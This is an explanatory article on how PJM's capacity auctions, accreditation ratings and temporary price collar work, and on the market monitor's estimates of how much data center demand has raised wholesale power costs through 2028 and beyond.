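# Why power supply in the PJM grid lags data center demand through 2028

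## How PJM pays for power plants to be available

PJM Interconnection (PJM) operates the high-voltage grid and the wholesale power markets in all or parts of 13 eastern US states and Washington, D.C., a region with more than 67 million people. According to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), power plants there had 184,202 megawatts (MW) of installed capacity at the end of 2025, and PJM billed $80.49 billion that year. PJM decides which plants run from hour to hour, though it does not own them. It also plans new transmission lines and holds auctions to make sure that enough plants will be available in future years. In its recent auctions, PJM has bought less capacity than its own reliability standard requires, and Monitoring Analytics names data center growth as the primary reason.

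The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US agency that regulates wholesale power markets. PJM keeps its market rules in a public document called a tariff, and it cannot change them without FERC's approval. Under the Federal Power Act, the main routes to a change are a proposal by PJM under section 205 and a complaint under section 206, in which someone else, such as a state government, argues that an existing rule is unjust. States oversee retail rates.

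Monitoring Analytics, headed by Joseph Bowring, is PJM's independent market monitor. FERC requires market monitors to report on the markets, watch the conduct of the companies in them, and evaluate the market rules. Monitoring Analytics also checks whether PJM follows the rules. It has no enforcement power and refers suspected violations to FERC. It takes strong positions, such as that large data centers should have to bring their own new power plants. Its cost figures come from PJM's billing data and are useful even to readers who disagree with those positions.

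### What makes up the wholesale cost of power

A utility that buys wholesale power in PJM pays mainly for energy, capacity and transmission. Energy is the electricity itself, which PJM prices by the megawatt-hour (MWh), the output of one megawatt over one hour. Capacity is a promise by a plant owner to produce power when the grid needs it, or by a customer to cut demand, and PJM pays for that promise separately from energy. Transmission charges cover the cost of the high-voltage lines. Smaller charges pay for ancillary services, such as short-term reserves, and for PJM's administration.

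The figures below, in dollars per MWh, come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026).

| Part of the cost | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $51.51 | $75.47 | +46.5% |
| Capacity | $8.11 | $19.34 | +138.5% |
| Transmission | $18.24 | $19.38 | +6.3% |
| Ancillary services and administration | $1.71 | $2.34 | +37% |
| Total | $79.57 | $116.53 | +46.5% |

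Capacity costs grew fastest, but energy accounts for about $24 of the $37 increase and capacity for about $11. Much of the rise in energy prices had little to do with a long-run shortage of power plants. For the first half of 2026, Monitoring Analytics attributed 45% of the increase in the real-time energy price to "transmission constraint penalty factors" and 35% to fuel and other consumables. The penalty factors are administrative prices, $2,000 per MWh by default, that PJM applies when a line exceeds its limit and no plant can relieve it. On the 500-kilovolt lines, these violations occurred mainly during Winter Storm Fern in January. Monitoring Analytics objects that PJM triggers many of the violations by lowering the line limits in its dispatch software, typically by 5%.

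An auction sets capacity costs before each delivery year, which runs from June 1 to May 31, so they vary less within that year than energy prices do. Energy cost $155.39 per MWh in January 2026 and $44.02 in April, but capacity cost about $43.4 million a day in both months. (This estimate is based on the monthly capacity charge and load, and leaves out a small adjustment for plants that PJM keeps running past their planned retirement.) The daily capacity cost rose to about $47.8 million in June, when a new delivery year began, and was the same in July.

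Some of the increase in capacity costs is also a recovery from an unusually low level. In nominal dollars, capacity cost $14.04 per MWh in 2010 and $13.95 in 2018, then fell to $3.61 in 2024. The 2026 figure is still higher than in any full year since PJM's present capacity market opened in 2007.

Utilities and competitive retail suppliers pay these charges to PJM and recover them from their customers. Axios' *Electricity auction stokes fears in Congress over rate hikes* (2025) mentions Dominion Energy and Pepco among the buyers in the capacity market. How quickly a change in the wholesale cost reaches a household bill depends on state rules and the supplier's contracts.

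### From a load forecast to a reliability requirement

For each delivery year, PJM buys most of its capacity in one main auction, the Base Residual Auction. The first input to the auction is a forecast of peak load, the highest demand PJM expects during the year. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) puts the forecast peak at 171,916 MW, 3.6% above the forecast for the previous delivery year.

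PJM then works out how much capacity it needs to serve that peak reliably. Its standard is that supply should fall short of demand no more than once in ten years, on average. *Installed Reserve Margin (IRM), Forecast Pool Requirement (FPR)* (Rocha-Garrido, 2026) sets out the calculation for 2029/2030. PJM's planners assumed a fleet with 203,004 MW of installed capacity and simulated it against weather patterns going back to 1993. They found that this fleet could meet the standard with a peak load of up to 166,521 MW. The fleet's capacity is about 21.9% larger than that peak. The planners subtract 1.5 percentage points for help PJM can expect from neighboring grids, which leaves an installed reserve margin of 20.4%.

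The next step is to convert installed capacity into accredited capacity, the part of a plant's size that PJM counts toward reliability. On average, PJM counts 76.68% of the fleet. Multiplying the two figures gives the forecast pool requirement:

(1 + 0.204) × 0.7668 = 0.9232

The reliability requirement is the forecast peak times this factor. For a hypothetical peak of 160,000 MW:

160,000 MW × 0.9232 = 147,712 MW of accredited capacity

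The requirement is smaller than the peak because it is measured in accredited megawatts, a stricter unit than installed megawatts. PJM would need about 192,600 MW of installed plants to supply the 147,712 accredited MW in this example.

### How much of each plant counts

Accreditation depends on the type of plant. PJM estimates how much each type would contribute in the hours when the grid is most likely to run short, and gives the whole class a rating. These are some of the ratings that Rocha-Garrido presented:

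| Type of resource | 2028/2029 | 2029/2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 96% |
| Customers who cut demand | 91% | 90% |
| Coal | 85% | 84% |
| Gas turbine that can also burn oil | 79% | 76% |
| Gas combined cycle | 78% | 75% |
| Gas turbine, gas only | 67% | 59% |
| Four-hour battery | 59% | 57% |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 37% |
| Solar with tracking panels | 10% | 7% |

A 1,000 MW combined cycle plant can therefore sell 750 MW of capacity for 2029/2030, and a 1,000 MW solar farm with tracking panels can sell about 70 MW. Most ratings fell because more of the shortage risk is now in winter, when gas plants and solar panels perform worse. Data centers contribute to this shift because they are growing so quickly that PJM expects more load from them each January than in the previous summer. Electric heating also adds to winter demand, while rooftop solar lowers the summer peak but has little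 effect on the winter one.

Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM bases these ratings on a small amount of data on extreme weather, and that it should rate each plant individually and pay for actual performance. PJM has about 60,000 MW of combined cycle gas plants, so cutting their rating by three percentage points removes about 1,800 MW of accredited supply without any plant closing.

However, lower ratings reduce the requirement as well as the supply. Rocha-Garrido held the fleet and the peak forecast at their 2028/2029 values and changed only the reserve margin and the ratings. Accredited supply fell by 3,273 MW and the requirement by 2,799 MW, so the gap between them widened by just 474 MW. With all the inputs updated, the gap widened by 1,277 MW, mainly because of the higher load forecast. These figures come from a planning model and do not predict the auction's outcome, but they suggest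 that accreditation alone explains little of the growing gap.

### Offers, the demand curve and the clearing price

Once the requirement is known, sellers offer their accredited megawatts at a price. Existing generators generally have to take part. Developers can offer unfinished plants, and companies can offer to have customers cut demand. Some utilities opt out of the auction and commit their own plants instead, and PJM subtracts their share from the amount it needs to buy. Monitoring Analytics reviews the limits on sellers' offers because a few large owners could otherwise push up the price.

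On the other side of the market there are no individual bids from customers. PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf, which sets how much it will pay for each quantity of capacity. The curve slopes downward, since an extra megawatt is worth less when reserves are already ample. Spees, Newell and Thompson (2025), of the consulting firm Brattle, proposed the following version, and PJM now uses its formula for the maximum price:

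- At 99% of the reliability requirement or less, PJM pays the maximum price.
- At 101.5% of the requirement, the price is half the maximum.
- At 106% of the requirement, the price is zero.

PJM bases the maximum price on the cost of building a new gas turbine. It takes 1.15 times the plant's annual cost per megawatt, then subtracts 75% of the plant's expected earnings from selling energy and ancillary services. However high those earnings are, the maximum is at least 0.2 times the plant's annual cost per megawatt.

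PJM ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them up to the point where they meet the curve. That point sets the clearing price, which PJM pays to every seller whose offer it accepts, including those that asked for much less. An area can clear at a higher price if transmission lines cannot bring in enough capacity from elsewhere. PJM will draw separate curves for 17 such areas in the 2029/2030 auction. It projects that two of them, the Dominion zone centered on Virginia and the ComEd zone in northern Illinois, could not import enough capacity over the lines in some emergencies.

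PJM quotes the clearing price in dollars per megawatt-day. At $325, one accredited megawatt costs:

$325 × 365 = $118,625 a year

The 1,000 MW combined cycle plant, accredited at 750 MW, would receive about $89 million a year. A data center that adds 100 MW to the forecast peak raises the capacity requirement by about 92.3 MW. Covering that increase would cost about $11 million a year, which the utility or supplier pays to PJM and passes on to its customers.

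### Why a small shortage raises the price of all capacity

The data center in this example also affects what everyone else pays, because the demand curve is steep around the reliability requirement and a change in the clearing price applies to every megawatt that PJM buys.

With the same hypothetical requirement of 147,712 MW and an assumed maximum price of $325, the proportions above mean that the price falls from $325 at about 146,235 MW to $162.50 at about 149,928 MW. It halves over a range of less than 3,700 MW. The example also assumes that all sellers have made low offers, so the amount of supply alone determines where the auction clears.

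With 149,000 MW on offer, the clearing price is about $203 per MW-day and buyers pay a total of $11.1 billion a year. If one owner retires 1,000 MW, the price rises to about $247 and the total to $13.4 billion. Buyers then pay $2.3 billion more a year, although the retired capacity had been earning only about $74 million. A higher load forecast has much the same effect because it shifts the demand curve to the right while supply stays the same.

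Once the price reaches its maximum, further losses of supply no longer raise it. In this example, when supply is below 99% of the requirement, losing another 1,000 MW leaves the price at $325, and PJM buys less capacity than it needs. PJM's recent auctions have ended this way. After its July 2026 auction, PJM described the consequence as slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk, which does not mean that blackouts are certain.

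### The price collar

For the delivery years 2026/2027 through 2029/2030, a temporary price ceiling and floor, together called a price collar, override the normal curve. On December 30, 2024, Pennsylvania and its governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC that the maximum price in PJM's auctions was unjust and unreasonable. Shapiro and PJM then reached an agreement, and PJM proposed a collar for two delivery years. FERC accepted the proposal and dismissed the complaint on April 21, 2025 (FERC, *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint*, 2025).

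The collar was supposed to end with 2027/2028, but in February 2026 the PJM Board decided to seek a two-year extension. The Board doubted whether the existing auction design suited the current investment climate and had ordered a review of the incentives to build (PJM, 2026). The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, reported that FERC approved the extension on April 28. The extension covers the auction that closed in July 2026 and the one that closes on December 15.

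People usually describe the ceiling as $325 per MW-day, but the tariff defines it as $256.75 per MW-day of installed capacity. The conversion uses the rating of a reference plant, a gas turbine that can also burn oil. When PJM counts 79% of such a plant:

$256.75 ÷ 0.79 = $325 per MW-day of accredited capacity

The floor works in the same way. PJM (2025) put it at $138.25 for installed capacity, which is $175 for accredited capacity.

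As a result, the ceiling rises when the reference plant's rating falls. At a rating of 78%, the ceiling was $329.17, the price that Axios reported from the July 2025 auction. For 2029/2030, the rating is 76%, so the ceiling is $337.83 and the floor is $181.91. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025) called this a mistake because the agreement with Shapiro had specified a maximum of $325.

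The conversion keeps the reference plant's revenue constant at the ceiling, but not that of other plants. Between 2028/2029 and 2029/2030, the most a nuclear plant can earn rises from $312 to about $324 per installed MW-day. The maximum for a gas-only turbine, whose rating fell by more, drops from about $218 to $199.

Monitoring Analytics also objected to the shape of the first collar. Cutting off the top of the curve created a flat section that extended past the reliability requirement, so PJM could pay the ceiling price even after buying slightly more capacity than it needed.

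The main argument for the collar is that it limits what customers pay while supply is short. The argument against it is that high prices are supposed to attract new plants, and PJM acknowledges that a cap below the normal curve can reduce investment. How much investment the collar deters depends partly on whether developers could respond to a higher price in time. Before a new plant can connect to the grid, its developer needs PJM's approval and a signed interconnection agreement. The interconnection queue is the list of proposed plants waiting for PJM to study and approve their connection.

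## What the market monitor said about 2028

Monitoring Analytics published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on May 14. Wholesale power in PJM cost $136.53 per MWh that quarter, up 75.5% from $77.78 a year earlier. In its press release, *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), Joseph Bowring described the energy market's results as competitive. But he said the results of the capacity auctions for 2025/2026, 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 were "not competitive, primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers."

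Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, wrote in its May report that data centers have had an "irreversible impact on PJM customers that will be paid through May 31, 2028," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Power Prices in Eastern U.S. Spike 76% Thanks to AI Data Centers*. Its annual report of March 12 had already described an "irreversible impact that will be paid through May of 2028", so the May version adds only the customers and the exact day. Marshall (2026), in *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, quotes a shorter statement from the May report, that the price impacts "have been very large and are not reversible." That statement also repeats the annual report.

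### What ends in May 2028

May 31, 2028 is the last day of the 2027/2028 delivery year. PJM held the main auction for that year in December 2025 and had not yet held one for any later year when Monitoring Analytics wrote the two reports. The date shows how far ahead PJM had bought capacity at the time and is not an estimate of when the shortage will end. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) reported in January that Monitoring Analytics attributed $23.1 billion of capacity costs over the same period, June 2025 through May 2028, to data centers.

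Customers had not yet paid most of that money when the May report came out. According to Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026), data center load in the last two auctions added $13.8 billion to customers' bills. Those auctions covered 2026/2027 and 2027/2028, and PJM only began charging for 2026/2027 on June 1, 2026, so in May customers had not yet paid any of the $13.8 billion.

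PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028/2029 has since extended fixed capacity prices through May 31, 2029, and brought the monitor's estimate of data center costs to $29.4 billion over four auctions. The auction that closes on December 15 will set prices for 2029/2030. In November, Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates had asked PJM to postpone that auction until it removes data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead in December could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

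Both reports also include a supply forecast. Monitoring Analytics wrote that PJM does not have enough capacity to meet the demand from large data centers and that capacity "will not be adequate in the foreseeable future." The monitor called this "a simple factual issue." That description fits the present shortage, which anyone can check against PJM's auction results. The claim that the shortage will last is a prediction, and Monitoring Analytics gave no date for it. The outcome depends on how many data centers actually open and how quickly developers can connect and build power plants.

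Customers would still owe the 2027/2028 capacity price even if enough plants opened in early 2028 to end the shortage. Any refunds FERC ordered for that year would not bring PJM closer to having enough plants.

### The rise from $77.78 to $136.53

Energy accounted for most of the first-quarter increase. Of the extra $58.75 per MWh, Monitoring Analytics attributed $42.90 to energy, $14.21 to capacity and $0.94 to transmission. Capacity rose by far the most in percentage terms (398%), but from less than $4 per MWh. The first quarter of 2025 was in the 2024/2025 delivery year, before auction prices rose sharply.

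Monthly figures presented by Monitoring Analytics in July show how much of this happened in January. They are in dollars per MWh, and the total includes ancillary services and administration.

| Month in 2026 | Energy | Capacity | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $155.39 | $15.90 | $17.38 | $191.00 |
| February | $82.06 | $17.00 | $18.18 | $119.79 |
| March | $40.38 | $21.21 | $21.25 | $85.14 |
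| April | $44.02 | $22.46 | $22.60 | $91.43 |
| May | $45.27 | $22.13 | $22.04 | $91.71 |
| June | $47.76 | $20.33 | $18.98 | $89.19 |

In January 2025 the total had been $92.97. In February 2026, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put the January 2026 figure at $193.49, and later revised it to $191.00. January accounts for about 60% of the increase in what customers' suppliers paid in the quarter. February and March together averaged about $103 per MWh, up roughly half from about $68 a year earlier. The $68 is an estimate made by subtracting January's amounts from the quarter's total cost and load.

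Winter Storm Fern brought severe cold in late January. The average real-time energy price for the quarter rose by $35.37 per MWh, and Monitoring Analytics divided the increase by cause:

- $14.92 came from fuel and other consumables.
- $9.73 came from transmission constraint penalty factors.
- $3.56 came from market power, where sellers' offers exceeded their costs.
- $1.26 came from the cost of emissions and $0.85 from scarcity pricing.

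Oil-fired plants, which are expensive to run, generated 43.2% more electricity. PJM also paid far more in uplift, which compensates plants that run on PJM's instructions but do not earn enough from the energy price to cover their costs. Uplift was $10.81 per MWh in January and below $1.30 in each of the next five months. Customers will not keep paying these costs through May 2028.

Different rules could return some of what customers pay for power. When a transmission line is full, customers on the expensive side pay more for energy than generators elsewhere receive. The difference, called congestion revenue, quadrupled to $2.02 billion in the quarter. Monitoring Analytics argues that all of it belongs to customers, but under PJM's rules they got back only 55.3% in the first ten months of the 2025/2026 planning period.

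The total averaged about $91 per MWh in April through June 2026, up 22% from about $74 in the same months of 2025. These averages are calculated by removing the first-quarter figures from those for the first half of each year. Capacity accounted for about $12 of the $16 difference, and energy for less than $3. The spring figures are therefore a better guide than the 76% increase to what the capacity auctions have added to the cost of power in an ordinary month.

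Even the spring increase will largely disappear from year-over-year comparisons, because capacity prices jumped in June 2025. PJM's daily capacity cost rose only about 10% when the next delivery year began in June 2026. Customers will still be paying the higher price, even though the annual increase will be smaller.

### How much of the cost comes from data centers

Wholesale power cost $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, calculated that it would have cost $103.40 without data centers' effect on capacity charges. The difference, which the monitor gives as $11.11, is 9.7% of the total. That is much smaller than the 76% increase that both Marshall and Bloomberg attributed to data centers in their headlines.

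The $11.11 comes from the capacity auctions, and it is possible to reproduce it approximately. In its annual report, Monitoring Analytics attributed $7.27 billion of the cost of the 2026/2027 auction to data centers, and its other totals imply $9.33 billion for 2025/2026. Spread evenly over the year, that is $19.9 million a day for 2026/2027 and $25.6 million a day for 2025/2026. The first half of 2026 had 151 days in the earlier delivery year and 30 in the later one:

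(151 × $25.6 million) + (30 × $19.9 million) = about $4.46 billion

PJM's customers used 404.7 million MWh in those six months, so the cost works out to about $11.02 per MWh, close to the monitor's figure. The estimate fell slightly, to $10.48 out of $116.53, when Monitoring Analytics added July, because all of July falls in 2026/2027, the year with the lower daily cost.

Utility Dive (2026) pointed out that Monitoring Analytics' $11.11 estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices. Such effects are likely, because higher demand makes PJM run more expensive plants, and heavier flows can push more lines to their limits. PJM's average hourly load in the first quarter was 3.1% higher than a year earlier, although the press release does not separate the effect of data centers from that of colder weather and other causes. Monitoring Analytics expects data centers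 to raise energy and transmission costs further, so the full effect is probably larger than the estimate, by an unknown amount.

The figure also covers capacity for data centers that may not be running yet. Monitoring Analytics compared the actual auction revenues with what they would have been without existing and forecast data center load. Customers pay for that capacity whether or not the data centers are running, because PJM buys it based on the forecast.

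Through capacity charges, data centers explain about $9 of the $38.34 increase between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, or roughly a quarter. This is the $11.11 minus about $1.94 per MWh, because data centers had already raised capacity costs in June 2025 by an amount equal to $1.94 when spread over that half-year. Without the subtraction, the share would be 29%.

PJM disputed that its prices were a sign of market failure. In an emailed statement that Marshall quoted, PJM spokesperson Jeff Shields called them "an accurate indication of the tightening supply and demand condition" and said the markets were working correctly. He also said PJM recognized the impact on consumers, and mentioned the extended price caps, new transmission projects and changes to market rules.

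PJM and its monitor largely agree on the cause. PJM (2026) wrote in an April filing to FERC that supply was struggling to keep pace with demand "driven primarily by large data centers." But PJM considers a high price the right signal when capacity is scarce, while the monitor, Monitoring Analytics, objects that the auctions charge all customers for a shortage that one group created.

The effect on household bills is also much smaller than 76%. ComEd, the utility serving northern Illinois, told Bloomberg that its average residential customer would pay $2 to $3 more per month because of a PJM capacity auction held in 2025.

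### Why refunds are hard to obtain

If the auction price for 2027/2028 turns out to have been too high, the filed rate doctrine would be the main obstacle to FERC lowering it and ordering refunds for customers. Under this rule of US utility law, a company may charge only the rate on file with the regulator, and nobody can change that rate retroactively.

PJM's tariff does not state a capacity price in dollars because FERC approves the auction rules before the auction sets a price. FERC has therefore treated the auction procedures as the filed rate. Once sellers have made binding offers under those procedures, changing the auction's inputs can count as changing the rate retroactively, even if nobody has paid anything yet.

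The courts have considered this issue in a case about the auction for 2024/2025. Sellers' offers became irrevocable on December 13, 2022. Before finalizing the results, PJM concluded that the reliability requirement for part of the Delmarva Power and Light zone, on the peninsula east of Chesapeake Bay, was wrong and would inflate prices there. FERC approved PJM's request under section 205 to correct the requirement, and a group of power producers and trade associations challenged that decision.

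On March 12, 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with the producers and vacated the part of FERC's orders that applied the correction to this auction. Chagares (2024), the chief judge, wrote that FERC had allowed a new rule to apply retroactively to a pending auction. FERC (2024) later summarized the court's reasoning as being that the correction altered the legal consequence of a past action. PJM had to recalculate the results with the original requirement, although it still considered that requirement mistaken. *OPC secures federal appeals court victory on capacity market mistake*, from the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, puts the cost to customers at $180 million.

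On April 22, 2024, a coalition that included public power companies, state commissions and consumer advocates filed a complaint against the result under section 206. FERC declined to grant relief because it believed the Third Circuit's decision had settled the matter. On January 13, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that this was a mistake and sent the case back to FERC (Henderson, 2026). According to Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Confirms FERC's Section 206 Authority to Reprice PJM Capacity Auctions* (2026), the Third Circuit had decided only whether PJM could amend its tariff under section 205, not whether FERC could grant relief under section 206.

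The ruling makes refunds possible but does not order any. The court described section 206 as a narrow exception to the filed rate doctrine and said it was not suggesting that the customers were necessarily entitled to a refund. The Federal Power Act also bars FERC from ordering refunds for any period before the date of the complaint.

PJM opposes a refund even though it had tried to prevent the high price. In its April 2026 comments, PJM argued that the decisive date was December 13, 2022, when the offers became irrevocable. The customers complained sixteen months later, and in PJM's view it doesn't matter that the delivery year had not yet begun. PJM also argued that FERC should refuse a refund even if the law permits one, because the auction can't be undone now that the delivery year has ended and because companies had already acted on the results. For example, the owner of two generating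 units at Vienna, in the Delmarva zone, had asked to retire them after seeing the first, lower prices, then withdrew the request after the prices were recalculated.

Reducing the price after the auction would also be unfair to sellers, because FERC could leave a plant with less than the offer on which it had committed to supply capacity. PJM warned that this could be confiscatory. It also argued that investors would hesitate to build new plants if regulators could reopen old auctions, which matters more when the region is short of capacity.

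For 2027/2028, customers would have an advantage over those in the Delmarva case because a complaint filed before the delivery year begins in June 2027 could, in principle, cover every payment. But PJM's argument about irrevocable offers would still apply, since the auction closed in December 2025.

Their claim of error would also be weaker than the one in the Delmarva case, where PJM itself had identified the wrong input. Monitoring Analytics objects to the 2027/2028 results because the auction included forecast data center load and produced prices that the firm does not consider competitive. FERC rejected a similar argument after buyers complained in 2008 that prices in PJM's first four capacity auctions were higher than a competitive market would have produced. It denied refunds because nobody had violated the tariff and the auctions had followed the tariff's rules.

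Even a successful complaint could take years. In spring 2026, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel noted in comments on another PJM case that a complaint consumer advocates filed in November 2024 was still pending. Customers can therefore reasonably expect the costs to be "irreversible" in practice, although the law allows for them to be reversed.

### What PJM can sell back

Money can return to customers through a refund or through the smaller incremental auctions that PJM holds after the main auction for the same delivery year. In these auctions, PJM can buy more capacity or release some that it no longer needs. Plant owners also use them to replace capacity that they promised but cannot deliver.

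Before each incremental auction, PJM updates its load forecast and recalculates the reliability requirement. If the requirement has increased, PJM submits a bid to buy the difference. If it has fallen, for example because data centers have canceled or postponed their plans, PJM offers to sell the difference. In the first and second incremental auctions, PJM ignores changes smaller than 500 MW or 1% of the earlier requirement, whichever is less. The proceeds count toward the final price that PJM charges utilities and suppliers.

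In the most recent example, PJM moved in the other direction, buying another 285.4 MW in March and releasing none, according to its *2026/2027 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2026). Almost half was for the Dominion zone, which has the largest concentration of data centers. The auction cleared at $164.70 per MW-day, about half the price in the main auction, but the final price to utilities and suppliers fell only from $329.43 to $329.08.

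The saving is so small because sellers from the main auction keep their original price for every megawatt PJM has already bought. In an incremental auction, PJM can only recover what buyers will pay for the surplus, which may be much less than it cost.

PJM has not published an estimate of what it could recover for 2027/2028, but a rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that it managed to release 5,000 MW at the March price:

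5,000 MW × $164.70 × 365 = about $301 million

The main auction for 2027/2028 cost $16.4 billion, so customers would get back less than 2% of that, or less than 4% if the resale price were twice as high.

PJM would also have trouble selling that much. It bases its offer price on the updated demand curve, and the 2027/2028 auction ended 6,517 MW below the reliability requirement. As long as PJM remains short, its existing capacity is valued on that curve at or near the maximum price. Buyers who can find replacement capacity for half that price have no reason to accept PJM's offer. The requirement would probably have to fall by more than the shortfall before PJM could release capacity cheaply enough to attract many buyers.

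For a lower forecast to close the gap, the requirement would have to fall by 6,517 MW, which corresponds to about 7,060 MW less peak load at the ratio PJM calculated for 2029/2030. According to Monitoring Analytics, the forecast for the 2027/2028 auction included 17,071 MW of data center load. The updated forecast would have to drop about two-fifths of that load, with no offsetting growth elsewhere.

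## Auction records: prices, shortfalls and the share due to data centers

PJM's capacity auction for 2024/2025 cleared at $28.92 per MW-day and cost $2.2 billion, and the next four auctions cost $63.6 billion in total. Most of the results below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The 208.7 MW and 6,516.6 MW shortfall figures come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor. Capacity is in accredited megawatts.

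| Delivery year | Auction held | Price per MW-day | Total cost | Capacity bought | Reserve margin (target) | Gap to the requirement | New and upgraded generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 135,684 MW | 18.5% (17.8%) | None | – |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 134,205 MW | 18.9% (18.6%) | 208.7 MW | 2,668 MW |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 134,478 MW | 14.9% (20.0%) | 6,516.6 MW | 774.3 MW |
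| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 138,318 MW | 14.7% (20.0%) | 6,831.3 MW | 524.7 MW |

The figures for new and upgraded generation appear in Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard* and start with 2026/2027, the first year of the price collar. All three auctions with the collar cleared at the maximum price it allowed.

The total for 2025/2026 is about $1.3 billion more than the regional price alone would produce, because some zones cleared at higher prices. PJM cautions that the totals differ from what customers pay, since some utilities own plants or hold contracts that protect them from the auction price.

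### Why the published shortfalls differ

For 2026/2027, the monitor found a small shortfall where PJM found a small surplus, because the monitor looked only at the auction. The auction needed to buy 134,519.5 MW and bought 134,310.8 MW, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. Utilities that supply their own capacity outside the auction had 347.7 MW more than they needed. Including that excess, the region was about 139 MW above its requirement, which is consistent with PJM's reserve margin of 18.9%.

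The much larger shortfall for 2027/2028 also has two published figures. PJM announced a gap of 6,623 MW in December 2025, according to Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM Capacity Auction Signals Higher Electricity Costs in 2026* (2025). Two months later, PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) gave 6,517 MW, which matches the monitor's figure. The difference is 106.5 MW of "price responsive demand", the amount by which customers commit to cut their use when energy prices are high. PJM subtracts this amount from the requirement.

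For 2028/2029, PJM bought 138,317.8 MW of accredited capacity in the auction, and self-supplying utilities committed another 10,863.8 MW. Together that is 6,831.3 MW less than the requirement of 156,013 MW. Measured in installed capacity, the shortfall is 8,716 MW. Power Magazine gives a higher total of 152,083.4 MW because it adds the utilities' installed capacity (13,765.6 MW) to the auction's accredited capacity, which makes the shortfall look smaller than 4,000 MW.

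The 2025/2026 auction exceeded its capacity target, but Monitoring Analytics wrote that PJM was short of capacity when the delivery year began on June 1, 2025. By then, PJM had raised its peak demand forecast for that year by 651 MW.

### High prices through May 2029

The July 2026 auction set the price for June 2028 through May 2029. The price fell 2.5%, but PJM bought more megawatts, so the total cost stayed at $16.4 billion, or about $45 million a day. The auctions for the three years from June 2026 through May 2029 total $48.9 billion. Buyers have not yet started paying the $32.8 billion for the last two years.

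The price fell because the price ceiling fell, after PJM raised the rating of the reference plant from 77% to 79%. The drop of $8.44 per MW-day saves buyers about $426 million over the year at the quantity PJM bought.

Higher ratings also account for much of the additional capacity. Gas plants sold 5,639 MW more than in the previous auction. According to Power Magazine, about 2,800 MW of this came from higher ratings for existing plants, 2,000 MW from coal plants converting to gas, and 180 MW from upgrades. The rest came from plants that had not taken part in the previous auction. Coal plants sold 2,941 MW less.

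Meanwhile, the reliability requirement rose by 3,613 MW. Growth of 1,374.5 MW in the forecast peak accounts for about 1,300 MW of that increase. The other 2,300 MW or so came from the forecast pool requirement, which rose from 0.926 to 0.9401 alongside the higher ratings. The change in accreditation therefore raised both supply and the requirement, and PJM remained about as short as before.

New and upgraded generation made up 0.4% of the capacity PJM bought. The owners of that generation will receive about $62 million of the $16.4 billion, at $325 per MW-day.

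### The 2028/2029 auction without the collar

PJM also simulated the July 2026 auction without the price ceiling and floor, using the same offers. The price would have been $554.72 per MW-day in most of the region and $776.69 in the ComEd zone in northern Illinois. The total cost would have been $29.7 billion, $13.3 billion more than the actual cost.

PJM would have bought just 76.8 MW more for that extra money, for a total of 138,394.6 MW. It had already accepted almost every offer of year-round capacity. Most of the capacity it turned down was winter-only, which PJM can buy only by matching it with summer-only capacity.

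With so little left to buy, supply would still have been about 96% of the requirement. PJM's demand curve reaches its maximum price when supply falls to 99% of the requirement, so $554.72 appears to be that maximum rather than a particular plant's asking price. ComEd's price would have been higher because of limits on how much capacity it can import.

Under the collar, every zone cleared at $325, so the auction gave developers no reason to prefer northern Illinois, where capacity would be most valuable. Stu Bressler, PJM's chief operating officer, acknowledged at a press briefing that the collar keeps prices from reflecting local supply and demand.

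PJM ran similar simulations for the two earlier auctions with a collar. Without the collar, the price would have been $388.57 for 2026/2027 and $529.80 for 2027/2028, with $542.83 in the Dominion zone. Monitoring Analytics estimated that these auctions would have cost $3.2 billion and $9.9 billion more without it, a combined $13.1 billion. Governor Shapiro's office claims the collar has saved $18.2 billion so far.

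All these estimates assume that sellers would have made the same offers. PJM wrote that it does not know how the offers would have changed without the collar.

### Does the collar deter investment?

PJM has provided arguments for both sides. In its February 2026 report on the 2027/2028 shortfall, it listed the collar among five contributing factors. PJM could not accept 809.6 MW that sellers had offered at prices above the ceiling. It said some of those offers reflected higher development costs, and others reflected what the owners could earn by selling capacity to neighboring regions.

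In the same month, PJM asked FERC to extend the collar. Bressler later said the reason was "a concern about the ability for developers and investors to build new resources" soon enough to benefit from a higher price. PJM held the 2028/2029 auction only about 23 months before the delivery year.

Evidence that the collar pushes capacity out of the region is limited. Owners exported or withdrew 1,426 MW of installed capacity from PJM's market for 2026/2027, 2,441 MW for 2027/2028 and 2,334 MW for the following year. Imports offered into the auctions fell by about 300 MW over the three years. This pattern is consistent with PJM's concern, but PJM also changed how it counts exports starting with 2027/2028, so it is unclear how much of the increase is real.

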